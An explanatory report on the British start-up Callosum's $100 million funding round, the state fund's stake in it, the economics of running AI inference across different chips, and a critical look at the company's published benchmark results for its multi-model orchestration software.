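# Callosum's $100 million funding round and the British state's stake in it

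## What is Callosum, and what did it announce in August 2026?

Callosum is a British software company whose product runs artificial intelligence (AI) on a mix of models and computer chips. On 20 August 2026 it announced that it had raised $100 million, or about £73.5 million according to UKTN's *Callosum raises £73.5m to ‘redefine how humanity computes’* (2026). The venture capital firm Atomico led the round, joined by two other venture firms, Plural and DCVC, and by Sovereign AI, a £500 million British government fund that invests in AI start-ups. The press release, reproduced in AlbionVC's *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer*, also mentions further investors without naming them.

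Callosum's software breaks an AI job into parts and sends each part to the model and chip that suit it. Many companies that use AI send every job to one large, expensive model running on one kind of chip, which Callosum's founders think wastes money. The company claims its customers get results faster and for less money.

### Models, tokens and chips

Callosum works on inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce outputs. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these during training by running the program over huge amounts of data. Training a given version of a model is a single large expense, while inference costs money every time someone uses the model.

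Language models read and write text in tokens, small pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and sellers usually price inference by the token. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a company database, so it uses many more tokens than a single question to a chatbot. To pay a supplier, for example, an agent reads the invoice, finds the matching order, compares the two, fills in a payment form and checks that the payment went through. Each step may need one or more calls to a model. An application's workload is all the computing it has to do to finish its tasks. DCVC, explaining its investment, describes agents that run thousands of operations behind the scenes and increase the number of tokens that companies buy.

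The steps in such a workload differ in difficulty. Copying a number from an invoice requires much less of a model than deciding whether a disputed charge is fair. Callosum hopes to exploit that difference, though its two founders do not say that every job has it. "Simple problems, single models are perfectly fine," one of them, Jascha Achterberg, told Kahn (2026) in *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads*. The company aims at longer tasks, such as automating payments or computer use.

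Anyone who runs a workload like this can choose which models to use. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time, and its maker usually keeps the parameters private and sells access. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can run it on hardware they choose. Callosum can send work to a private model through its maker's service, but it can't move that model to a different chip, as it can with an open-weight model. Achterberg told Lunden (2026), in *Callosum raises $100M to build an alternative to winner-takes-all in AI*, that the company had no AI model developers among its partners yet, and that the first would probably be open-source and open-weight ones.

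The other choice is the AI chip, the processor on which the model runs. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, and Nvidia dominates that market. Google makes its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has one called Trainium. The American company Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Callosum calls a system "heterogeneous" if it combines different models, different kinds of chip, or both. The company sells orchestration, the software that decides which model and which chip does each part of the work, and in what order.

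### The founders and the name

Danyal Akarca, the chief executive, and Achterberg, the chief technology officer, met at the University of Cambridge around 2019, while both were doing doctorates in computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical and computer models. Ian Hogarth describes their other work in *Why we invested in Callosum*. Achterberg began working with Google DeepMind during his doctorate and then worked on chips at Intel. Akarca leads a team at I-X, Imperial College London's AI initiative. He has also received funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, to study neuromorphic computing, which means hardware modelled on nerve cells. Hogarth is a partner at Plural, which invested in Callosum, so he has an interest in praising the pair, but these are plain facts about their careers.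 Their experience covers both of the fields Callosum is trying to join.

The company takes its name from the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. The founders argue that the brain became intelligent by combining many specialised circuits, not by copying one type of neuron billions of times. They expect AI to develop the same way, with many models working together on many types of chip. The analogy explains where the idea came from, but it is weak evidence about computing costs because brains and data centres work under very different constraints. The Next Web's *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* calls the engineering thesis an open question in the field.

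Akarca and Achterberg founded Callosum in Cambridge, and its headquarters are in London, according to the government's UK Sovereign AI Fund in *Our first investments* (2026). A joint announcement by Callosum and Cerebras (2026) also puts the headquarters in London. The Next Web called Callosum a Cambridge company in August, but had described it as London-based six months earlier in *Callosum raises $10.25 million to challenge entrenched AI compute models* (2026).

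### From founding to the August round

Akarca and Achterberg set up the company in 2025, according to Vestbee's *Callosum raises $100M seed round to build heterogeneous AI infrastructure* (2026). They worked without publicity until 26 February 2026, when they announced a first round of $10.25 million led by Plural. Three individuals also invested their own money: Charlie Songhurst, who once led strategy at Microsoft; Stan Boland of the self-driving car company FiveAI; and John Lazar, a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering.

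Akarca, Callosum's chief executive, told Kahn that ARIA was giving the company a separate research grant and was not an investor in that $10.25 million round. DCVC, which invested in the later round, also describes the agency's money as non-equity funding. Tech.eu's *UK AI infrastructure startup Callosum challenging AI Silicon Valley “monoculture”* listed ARIA among those who supplied the $10.25 million, but this report follows Akarca's account because he was speaking about his own company's shareholders and DCVC agrees with him.

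On 16 April Sovereign AI named Callosum as its first investment. According to the August press release, this was the same commitment that the August round made "official". Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in the same release that the government had announced the fund's "plans to invest" in April. This explains why UKTN could still describe the August round as the fund's first investment.

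Reports of talks about a much larger round appeared in May. According to The Next Web, Callosum was seeking up to $100 million, or roughly £75 million, and it eventually raised the full amount. In June the government published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware that named Callosum. The company announced the new round in August, less than six months after its first, and raised nearly ten times as much.

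On 20 August, Callosum also announced the partnership with Cerebras, which will let customers use Cerebras chips through Callosum's software. It launched its product, Tailored Inference, the same day. Tailored Inference is a family of application programming interfaces (APIs) that let a developer's program send work to Callosum and get results back. SiliconANGLE's *AI workload optimization startup Callosum raises $100M* (2026) describes it as a cloud service that supports AI chips from more than half a dozen companies.

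It is unclear how much of this a new customer could buy on the day of the announcement. According to the press release, "a selection" of the interfaces was going live and the platform was already in production. Lunden could not tell from the product page, which invited potential customers and suppliers to get in touch, whether the product had launched commercially. Both accounts could be true if Callosum was already serving some customers by arrangement and opened only part of the service more widely in August.

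### Who invested, and what the money is for

A seed round is an early sale of shares in a start-up. Buyers receive equity, or part-ownership of the company, and make money only if their shares rise in value. When a round has several buyers, the lead investor normally negotiates the terms. Callosum's lead investor was Atomico, which Lunden describes as one of the biggest venture capital firms in Europe. Tech.eu's *Callosum raises $100M seed round* quotes the phrase "significant participation" to describe the involvement of Plural, DCVC and Sovereign AI, and says angel investors also took part.

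The full list of investors remains unpublished, but some of the unnamed ones have since identified themselves. Norrsken VC's *Building the intelligence system for the next era of AI* (2026) repeats the company's list and adds Norrsken VC. AlbionVC very probably belongs on it too. Its investment director, Sebastian Hunte, wrote of the founders that "there was never a doubt we would back them", though AlbionVC gives no date or amount. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Atomico on Callosum’s US$100 Million Series Seed* (2026), from the lead investor's law firm, refers only to "other investors and angels".

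The company plans to spend the money on developing its technology, working more closely with chip makers and hiring. According to DCVC, it will also buy computing resources. That could be a large expense for a business that sells inference, because someone has to pay for the chips even when customers' work doesn't fill them. In February the founders told Kahn that they also wanted to expand into the United States and start building some hardware infrastructure of their own. Akarca has not ruled out designing chips one day, according to *英国AI初创企业Callosum融资1亿美元 与Cerebras建立合作以挑战英伟达* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. Callosum hasn't broken down the spending, so it's impossible to tell how much of the $100 million will go on software and how much on renting or buying machines.

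### What Callosum did not publish

The most important missing number is the valuation, the price that the round put on the whole company. Without it, outsiders cannot work out what share the August investors bought. Their combined share is $100 million divided by the company's value after the round, including the new money. At a hypothetical valuation of $400 million, they would own a quarter of Callosum, and at $1 billion, a tenth. Calculating any one investor's share also requires the amount that investor paid, which is missing too.

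Bloomberg reported the round on the day but did not give Callosum's valuation or the size of the British fund's investment. It called that investment "significant", according to HedgeCo.Net's *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026). HedgeCo.Net also warns readers against treating Callosum as a unicorn, a private start-up worth at least $1 billion. The warning is fair, because a $100 million round makes people think of a billion-dollar company, and nothing that Callosum or its investors have published supports or rules out that valuation.

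The Next Web also reported that Callosum had not put out a statement of its own, which can only have been true for part of the day. The press release was circulating on 20 August, the joint announcement with Cerebras is dated the same day and quotes Akarca, and UKTN quoted a post about the round from Callosum's blog. The Next Web credits the news to Bloomberg and probably wrote its article before the company's material came out. Its larger complaint stands, because none of those texts gives the valuation or anyone's share.

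### One of the largest seed rounds in Europe?

The press release calls this "one of the largest seed rounds ever raised in Europe". Most of the sources that repeat the phrase have an interest in the deal. Norrsken VC is an investor, and the law firms Latham & Watkins and Proskauer (2026) advised Atomico on it. None of them gives a ranking to support the claim. UKTN claims more narrowly that the round is among the largest at this stage by a company based in the United Kingdom.

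The wording is loose enough to be true, but the round was not a record. The French AI developer Mistral raised €105 million, about $113 million at the time, in its seed round in June 2023. American investors have funded much larger seed rounds, and a16z's *Investing in Unconventional* announced one of $475 million for Unconventional AI, which is designing more efficient AI hardware.

The ranking also depends on what companies choose to call their rounds, since no rule limits the size of a seed round or the number of rounds before it. Callosum had already sold shares once, in February, and the August press release calls that sale a "pre-seed" round, which left the "seed" label available for the August round. If the company had called the August round a Series A, the usual name for the stage after seed, the same $100 million would have been compared with different, generally larger deals.

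## Why does running AI cost so much, and why might a mix of chips cost less?

Callosum's idea rests on the fact that a language model does two kinds of work when it answers a prompt, and that each leaves a different expensive part of the chip idle. A company that buys one kind of chip for everything therefore pays for equipment it can't fully use.

Inference now accounts for much of the demand for AI chips. Nvidia had a backlog of millions of chips in early 2026, and *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share intended for inference at about two-thirds. That figure covers only Nvidia's orders, not all AI computing.

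Agents are one reason for the demand. Cerebras (2026), which sells fast inference, estimates that agents writing code generate about 15 times as many tokens per query as a chatbot. Agents also read a lot, because each new call to the model usually includes the instructions and everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000, although the finished record contains only 20,000. A server can avoid much of this rereading if it has enough memory to keep its earlier results.

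### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference begins with prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch some of the model's parameters (weights) and apply them to every token before fetching more. It does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

The model then writes its answer, a phase called decode. It produces one token at a time because each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every new token. The chip does little arithmetic on each byte it reads, so decode speed depends mostly on how fast the weights arrive from memory.

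The KV cache connects the two phases. As the model processes a token, each layer calculates a "key", which the model uses to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", which holds the information to be passed to them. Neither changes afterwards, so the server keeps both in the cache to save the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows with every token read or written.

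### How fast can a chip write?

For one user on one chip, a simple division gives the upper limit on decode speed:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). AMD's MI355X GPU reads 8 terabytes (TB) a second, according to Converge Digest, so reading all the parameters once takes at least 8.75 milliseconds. The chip has to do this for each token, so it can generate at most about 114 tokens a second for one user.

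Operators can raise the limit by splitting the weights among several chips that read their shares at the same time. Many newer models also use only some of their weights for each token. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion at a time.

Faster arithmetic would barely help a single user. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) lists Nvidia's Rubin GPU as able to read 19.2 TB from memory and do 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations each second. The 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Rubin could do that arithmetic in 0.008 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes about 3.6, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. With a 4,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes 32 milliseconds, which is longer than reading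 the weights because the chip needs to read them only once. In Hadidi's computer model of larger systems, doubling memory bandwidth cut the time per output token by 39–49%, while doubling arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

### Sharing each read among many users

Operators make decode cheaper by serving many users together, called batching. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to write one token for each user. It also has to read every user's KV cache, and the total grows with the number of users. Wei and colleagues put the cache at about 2 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token prompt.

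Suppose 64 people share the MI355X and each has a 2 GB cache. The chip now reads 198 GB at every step, which takes about 25 milliseconds. Each person gets at most 40 tokens a second instead of 114, but the chip's total output rises to about 2,600. If it rents for $5 an hour, the minimum cost falls from about $12 per million tokens to about 54 cents. (The rent is hypothetical, but *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) cites a price of $4.59 for Nvidia's older H200 in October 2026.)

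The price of a token depends heavily on how long the customer will wait. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that was meant to run 2.5 times as fast. Some customers will pay a lot for speed, which has created a market for chips with much faster memory.

### The same sum with memory on the chip

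GPUs keep weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Cerebras puts its main memory on the processor itself, using a faster type called SRAM. Xie, Nanos and Kan report that the company's WSE-3 wafer has 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21 petabytes (PB), or 21,000 TB, a second. The newer WSE-3 Turbo reads 43.2 PB a second, according to a Cerebras press release published by AI Infra Summit (2026). The table's specifications for AMD's newer MI450 GPU come from Tom's Hardware.

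| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Time to read 70 GB | Limit for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB | 8.75 ms | 114 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB | 3.6 ms | 274 |
| AMD MI450 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB | 3.6 ms | 280 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21 PB | 0.0033 ms | 300,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB | 43.2 PB | 0.0016 ms | 617,000 |

In March Cerebras advertised speeds of up to 3,000 tokens a second, about 1% of the 300,000 that its memory speed would allow, though on models of other sizes. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode, also includes memory capacity, arithmetic and the time chips spend coordinating with one another. When memory is this fast, those other factors limit speed the most.

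The wafer's weakness is its memory capacity. The 70 GB model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras would have to put some layers on a second. Together, the two wafers would have 18 GB left, enough for nine of the 2 GB caches, whereas the MI355X would have room for 109.

### What each kind of chip offers

GPUs are flexible. They handle both phases, hold large models and many users' caches, and have the most mature software. But the HBM they use is expensive. Wei and colleagues say it makes up 45% of the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's B200, up from 18% for the older A100. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, found that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025.

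Much of that memory speed goes unused in prefill. Wei and colleagues found that an A100 left about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle while reading a 4,000-token prompt. In decode, the arithmetic units are underused instead. For one typical step of the calculation, *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 93% use of the A100's main arithmetic units in prefill and up to 36% in decode, while the chip's power consumption hardly fell.

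Cerebras wafers are best at decode for customers who want very fast answers. Xie, Nanos and Kan estimate that the parts for one CS-3, the machine built around a WSE-3, cost about $450,000, including a separate memory server. The wafer draws 25 kilowatts and has slow connections to other machines. The CS-4, announced in August, has three Turbo wafers, according to StorageReview. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that Cerebras doubled the speed by running the same design at twice the clock rate with far more power, so each wafer still has 44 GB of memory. Ma and Patterson argue that chips relying on SRAM alone are insufficient for today's models, and note that Cerebras later had to add external memory. They work at Google, which makes a competing chip, but the capacity figures support their argument.

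Amazon's Trainium3 is closer to a GPU. Xie, Ahmad and Chu report that it delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. Customers have so far only been able to rent it through AWS, but Amazon plans to sell the chips from 2027. AWS also has an older line, Inferentia, designed for inference, not training. Hadidi's catalogue classes Inferentia2 with Trainium2 and Google's TPUs as custom chips with HBM.

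Low-power chips suit companies that want to run AI in an ordinary server room. The chip maker Axelera has announced a 400-watt design for a six-kilowatt server that needs only air cooling. In an interview in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* (Stevens, 2026), one of its executives said the server could perform like a data-centre GPU, and that a rack of GPUs costs at least $1 million. To compare the two, a company would need measured results on its own models, because a lower power rating doesn't by itself make each token cheaper.

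### Giving prefill to one chip and decode to another

If each phase wastes a different part of the chip, an operator can try buying separate chips for each phase. Operators already run the two phases on separate groups of identical GPUs, mainly so that long prompts don't interrupt other users' answers. Using a different kind of chip for each phase is newer, and several large suppliers began offering it in 2026.

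AMD and Cerebras have the best-documented pairing in commercial use. AMD GPUs do the prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines do the decode. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that the pair achieved five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3 machines alone, without slowing the answers. Cerebras measured this on 14 November on its public service for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. The result shows that adding GPUs makes better use of Cerebras's scarce wafers, but not that the pair costs less than GPUs alone. In July, AMD (2026) had forecast a gain of up to fivefold, but that was a modelled estimate for a different AI model on newer AMD hardware.

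On 1 December Nvidia and Cerebras announced a similar system, in which Nvidia's GB300 GPUs read the prompts. AWS introduced its own pair of chips the same day. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a new SRAM chip that takes over decode from Trainium3. Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and peaks at 2,200 on the pair. The pair is in limited preview, and AWS hasn't given a cost per token at that speed.

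Wei and colleagues tested a mixed system that used four Tenstorrent p150 cards for prefill and one A100 for decode. The p150 costs about $1,300 and has GDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory than HBM. The baseline was two A100s, one for each phase. They measured how many requests each system could handle while answering at least 90% of them within set time limits. The mixed system handled 3.2 times as many as the baseline with a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.85 times as many with a 32-billion-parameter one. With the smallest model, it handled 24 requests a second, compared with 45.6 for the baseline, because one A100 could read the short prompts faster than the four p150s. The mixed system's best result per dollar was 4.8 times the baseline.

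Park and colleagues used the same two types of chip the other way round, with A100s for prefill and Tenstorrent cards for decode. Their system was up to 2.03 times as cost-efficient as one made only of GPUs, with performance at most 7.88% lower.

The two sets of measurements are compatible, even though they suggest that opposite arrangements could save money. When Park and colleagues compared four A100s with four Tenstorrent cards, the A100s were 2.52 times as fast in prefill but only 1.16 times as fast in decode. At that rate, four of the cheaper Tenstorrent cards would beat a single A100 at prefill. Wei and colleagues found the same with their 32-billion-parameter model, except on very long prompts.

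The results depend more on chip prices than either paper's headline suggests. Park and colleagues' figures imply about $6,900 for an A100 and $1,400 for a Tenstorrent card. At those prices, the Tenstorrent cards did about four times as much decode per dollar as the A100 and, by the same arithmetic, about twice as much prefill. Much of the saving therefore came from using a cheaper chip, and only part from matching chips to phases. Wei and colleagues assumed a wider price gap, with a Tenstorrent card costing one-twelfth as much as an A100. With the other study's prices, their best result falls from 4.8 times the baseline to about 3.5 times. That is still a large gain, but the A100 dates from 2020, so neither result shows how much a buyer would save compared with the newest GPUs.

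### What mixing costs

A split system has to move the KV cache from the prefill chip to the decode chip before the answer can continue. Wei and colleagues calculate that a 2 GB cache takes 100–200 milliseconds to cross a fast data-centre network, or 10–15% of the prefill time. Their system hides most of the delay by sending each layer's results while the chip works on the next layer. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) reports that the usual design sends every new turn of a conversation back through the prefill machine, which has no copy of the cache for the answer the decode machine has just written. An agent that takes dozens of turns could therefore need dozens of transfers.

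Chips from different makers also store the cache differently. Tenstorrent's cards use a compact number format and arrange the data in tiles, while the A100 software uses a different format and arranges the data in rows. The two research groups each wrote code to handle this for one pair of chips. Park and colleagues transferred 2.56 GB about 25 times as fast as by simply copying it through the host computers' memory. This approach is harder to extend to many kinds of chip. Callosum supports at least seven, and with seven there are 42 ways to run prefill on one kind and decode on another. A common format would reduce the number of converters needed, but each kind of chip would still need its own software to run the models.

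Idle hardware can cancel the saving. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested models that reason at length before they answer, using one GPU for prefill and an identical one for decode. Splitting the work made the service worse because the prefill GPU had little to do while the decode GPU fell behind. A different ratio of chips might have fixed that, but the right ratio changes with the length of the prompts and answers. Cerebras acknowledges the problem in its announcement with AWS. It recommends split systems for large, stable workloads but says most customers have a mix of workloads, for which running both phases on one system is still ideal.

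Software that reassigns chips as demand changes could recover some of the loss. Hadidi modelled operators who had bought hardware before they knew which AI models they would run. Operators who kept their original arrangement lost a median of 36% of the requests they could otherwise have served on time for the same power. Dividing the work differently among the chips they already owned reduced the median loss to 9%.

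## How does Callosum split a task among different models and chips?

Tailored Inference breaks a request into parts and chooses which model should do each part and which chip should run that model. Callosum has described two tests in some detail. The choice of chip matters a lot in the first, where the system answers questions about a long text, while the choice of model matters most in the second, where an agent shops on a website. The results show large savings, but much of the money saved comes from switching away from an expensive model, which a customer could do without mixing models or chips.

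### One request from start to finish

A request begins when a developer's program calls one of Callosum's APIs. Customers can use Callosum just to run a good model on fast hardware, or they can let it choose the models, algorithms and chips for a whole workload.

At the second level, the software first turns the task's steps into separate modules, which SiliconANGLE calls blocks. AI Engineer's *Callosum*, a profile by the organisers of a conference for AI developers, describes reusable blocks that combine calls to AI models with deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. Such code can add up a column of figures at almost no cost and without the mistakes a language model might make.

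The software then gives each block a model, using cheap models for simple blocks and frontier models for difficult ones. Next it places each model on the chip that can run it most efficiently within the customer's limits on cost, energy and speed. DCVC's *Callosum* describes finding the most efficient models and chips for a task "on a given schedule", so a job that can wait until the evening may suit a slower, cheaper chip than one with a customer waiting. Callosum can choose the chip only for an open-weight model, so the full method needs open-weight models that are good enough for the work. The software then combines the results and sends one response to the developer's program.

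Suppose a company sends in a scanned invoice and asks whether to pay it. A small model that can process images could read the supplier's name and the amounts. Ordinary code could check the total and look up the matching order. A frontier model would run only if the invoice and the order disagreed, so most invoices would not need it.

Round Treasury, a Callosum customer with a similar task, uses Callosum's software to extract data from invoices and receipts. An AI Engineer profile repeats Callosum's report that the average time per document fell from 15.9 seconds to 2.1. But the profile doesn't identify the model or chip behind the 15.9 seconds, so the improvement could have come from a faster chip, a smaller model or better-organised work.

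### How the software chooses

Callosum's engineers originally made these choices by hand. In *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence*, a talk at a conference for AI developers, founding engineer Adrian Bertagnoli (2026) said the team had started with "bespoke decisions" that matched certain simple subtasks with simple models. He said it had since built an automation layer that detects how complex a task is and predicts the best model and hardware for it.

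AI Engineer's *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (2026), the organisers' write-up of the talk, points out that he didn't explain how the predictor works or how often it is right. This gap is important because sending a hard block to a weak model can ruin everything that follows, whereas sending an easy block to an expensive model only wastes a little of the customer's money.

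If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step works 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time. With a cheaper model that completes each step 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time.

Software can reduce this risk by trying the small model first and repeating the step with a large one if the result is bad. If the small model costs a fortieth as much, a failed attempt adds 2.5% to the cost of the step, while a successful one saves 97.5%. Detecting a bad result is the hard part. Code can check an invoice total more easily than it can check whether a model has misunderstood a complaint.

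### How recursive language models work

Callosum's long-text test extends a method from *Recursive Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Language models tend to give worse answers as their prompts get longer, even when the prompt fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. The method is meant to avoid this problem by keeping the long text out of the model's prompt.

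Their system stores the text as a variable in a Python session, where a model can run code and keep the results for later. The main model, called the root, receives only a short description of the text, including its length and how to access parts of it. It then writes code to look at a few passages, search for keywords or cut the text into pieces. The code can also send a piece to another model call with a question about it, looping over thousands of pieces and saving the answers as variables. The root receives only a short extract of what the code prints, so its prompt stays small. The session ends when the root stores its final answer in a designated variable.

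The method is "recursive" because those further calls can open their own Python sessions and make more calls. In the simplest version, with a recursion depth of one, they just answer the question.

The MIT researchers tested the method on several benchmarks, including OOLONG, which Callosum later used too. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark to test whether models can classify many small items in a long text and then count or compare them. In the part that the MIT researchers used, the text is a long list of questions from different categories. For example, "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?" is a question about an entity. The model might have to determine whether entity questions are more common than another type. Each question is easy to label, but the model has to label nearly all of them and count them accurately. Bertsch and colleagues found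 that most models scored below 50% on texts of about 128,000 tokens.

On texts of 131,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 44% by itself, at an average cost of 14 cents a task. The recursive version scored 56% but cost 43 cents, about three times as much, because it had to send almost the entire text through further calls in addition to the root's work.

Recursion can save money when most of the text is irrelevant, because the system can search for promising documents and skip the rest. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, each task came with 1,000 documents containing 6–11 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimate that just having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read them all would cost $1.50–2.75. Their recursive system cost 99 cents per task on average and answered 91% of the questions correctly.

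A small independent test found that the method can also lower scores. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested it with two open-weight models on OOLONG texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. Recursion raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0% to 42% but lowered Kimi K2's from 87% to 60%. Each result comes from a single run of only 20 questions. Without recursion, DeepSeek had found the answers but written them in the wrong format, so its gain doesn't cleanly measure better reasoning.

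On a simpler task, finding one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek alone got every answer right in an average of 3.6 seconds. With recursion, it got 85% right and took 89 seconds. With a second level of recursion, it got 70% right and took almost six minutes. In one of those runs, DeepSeek was supposed to find made-up "magic numbers" in the text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Callosum's software therefore has to decide whether to split a task before it decides where to send the parts.

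### Sending the calls to other models and chips

Callosum kept the recursive method but changed where the calls go, an approach it calls "heterogeneous recursion". In the system Bertagnoli describes, a coding agent searches a file and extracts parts of it, as in the original. The software then sends each extract to a model and a chip that suit it.

A smaller model might handle these calls because each one involves a short text and a simple question. *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (Zhang and Khattab, 2026) argues that a good harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its calls, turns an unfamiliar task into calls that each resemble something the model learned in training. The paper explains how models could handle new tasks, not how to make inference cheaper, but a call that is familiar to a large model may well be familiar to a small one too.

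The MIT researchers had already mixed models, although Bertagnoli said that the original system passes each extract to an identical agent. In the paper's GPT-5 experiments, they used GPT-5 as the root and GPT-5-mini for the calls to balance ability against cost. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a longer version of Zhang and Khattab's article, includes instructions that let the root specify a different model for each call, although the experiments used the same one throughout. Callosum's addition was to choose among different makers' models and chips together.

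Callosum compared its system with recursive GPT-5 on OOLONG. The table combines figures from the company's technical post and Bertagnoli's talk. Meta's Llama-70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B are open-weight models, and SambaNova is another American chip maker.

| Model | Chip | Cost compared with recursive GPT-5 | Speed compared with recursive GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Cerebras | 4.8 times cheaper | 5.5 times faster |
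| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras | 7 times cheaper | 5 times faster |
| GPT-OSS-120B | SambaNova | 12 times cheaper | 3 times faster |

Bertagnoli said that the baseline cost about $3.75 a task. Based on that figure, Callosum's system with GPT-OSS-120B would cost about 54 cents a task on Cerebras and 31 cents on SambaNova. The MIT researchers' own recursive system, with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, averaged 43 cents on OOLONG, about 11 cents less than Callosum's system on Cerebras and 12 cents more than on SambaNova.

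The two sets of costs may not be comparable. OOLONG includes texts of many lengths, up to about 4 million tokens, and Callosum may have used longer ones than the MIT researchers did. Callosum may also have used full GPT-5 for every call. Costs also vary a lot between runs, and Zhang and colleagues found that a few runs in which the system struggled raised the average. But if the texts were similar, a customer could have got most of Callosum's saving by using GPT-5-mini for the calls, without changing chips or suppliers. Callosum would have a stronger case if it had beaten the combination of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

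The speed figures also depend on whether calls run one at a time or in parallel. In the MIT researchers' code, each call waits for the previous one to finish, and they warn that such choices strongly affect running times. The instructions in the 2026 follow-up include a command for making many calls at once. If Callosum ran its own calls in parallel but the baseline's in sequence, part of the fivefold speed-up would come from that difference rather than from Cerebras's chips.

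It is also unclear how accurate the cheaper systems were. Bertagnoli said they emulated the performance of a frontier model, but AI Engineer notes that he didn't compare their accuracy in the talk. A customer would need that comparison to judge whether the savings from a system that costs a seventh as much are worth any loss of accuracy.

OOLONG suits this approach particularly well. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that, for the benchmark's artificial texts, a system could ask a model to label each item and then count the labels with ordinary code. They added a second set of tasks, made from transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, because those are harder to break up. Players may discuss one event for a long time, return to it later or change what happened. A system's result on the artificial texts is therefore little evidence of how well it would handle work like this.

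Callosum also tested its recursive system against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on activity logs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Logs suit the method too, because each entry normally has a date and an account name that code can use to discard most of a log before any model reads it.

### How much of the saving comes from the chip?

Two of the three OOLONG results are for GPT-OSS-120B, run on different chips. The model was about 1.7 times cheaper on SambaNova and about 1.7 times faster on Cerebras. These results suggest that the better chip depends on whether a customer cares more about cost or speed.

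Cerebras also appears twice, once with GPT-OSS-120B and once with Llama-70B. GPT-OSS-120B was about 1.5 times cheaper but slightly slower. Changing the open-weight model affected the cost almost as much as changing the chip.

Both effects are much smaller than the gap between these systems and GPT-5. Even the most expensive of the three was 4.8 times cheaper than the baseline. That gap combines the change of model with the change of chip. Callosum can't separate them by running GPT-5 on Cerebras, because GPT-5 is a private model, but it could run GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. If that cost about as much as running it on Cerebras, the saving over GPT-5 would come from the model. If it cost far more, much of the saving would come from the chip.

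### Shopping with two models

The second test used the shopping tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark in which an agent has to look at web pages as well as read them to complete tasks. Callosum paired Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that can process images and has only 8 billion parameters.

The pair completed 66% of the tasks, according to Callosum's technical post, compared with 56% and 53% for two earlier systems. Bertagnoli said the comparison was with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5, but according to a correction in AI Engineer's write-up, the earlier systems were complete agents with their own software for managing the task. The test therefore doesn't show that Callosum's pair beat those models used alone.

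The post's text says the improvement over the previous best is 25%, but its chart shows an increase from 56% to 66%, a relative improvement of 18%. The 25% figure comes from comparing 66% with the weaker system's 53%. Bertagnoli gave both the 18% and 25% figures in his talk, each for a different competitor.

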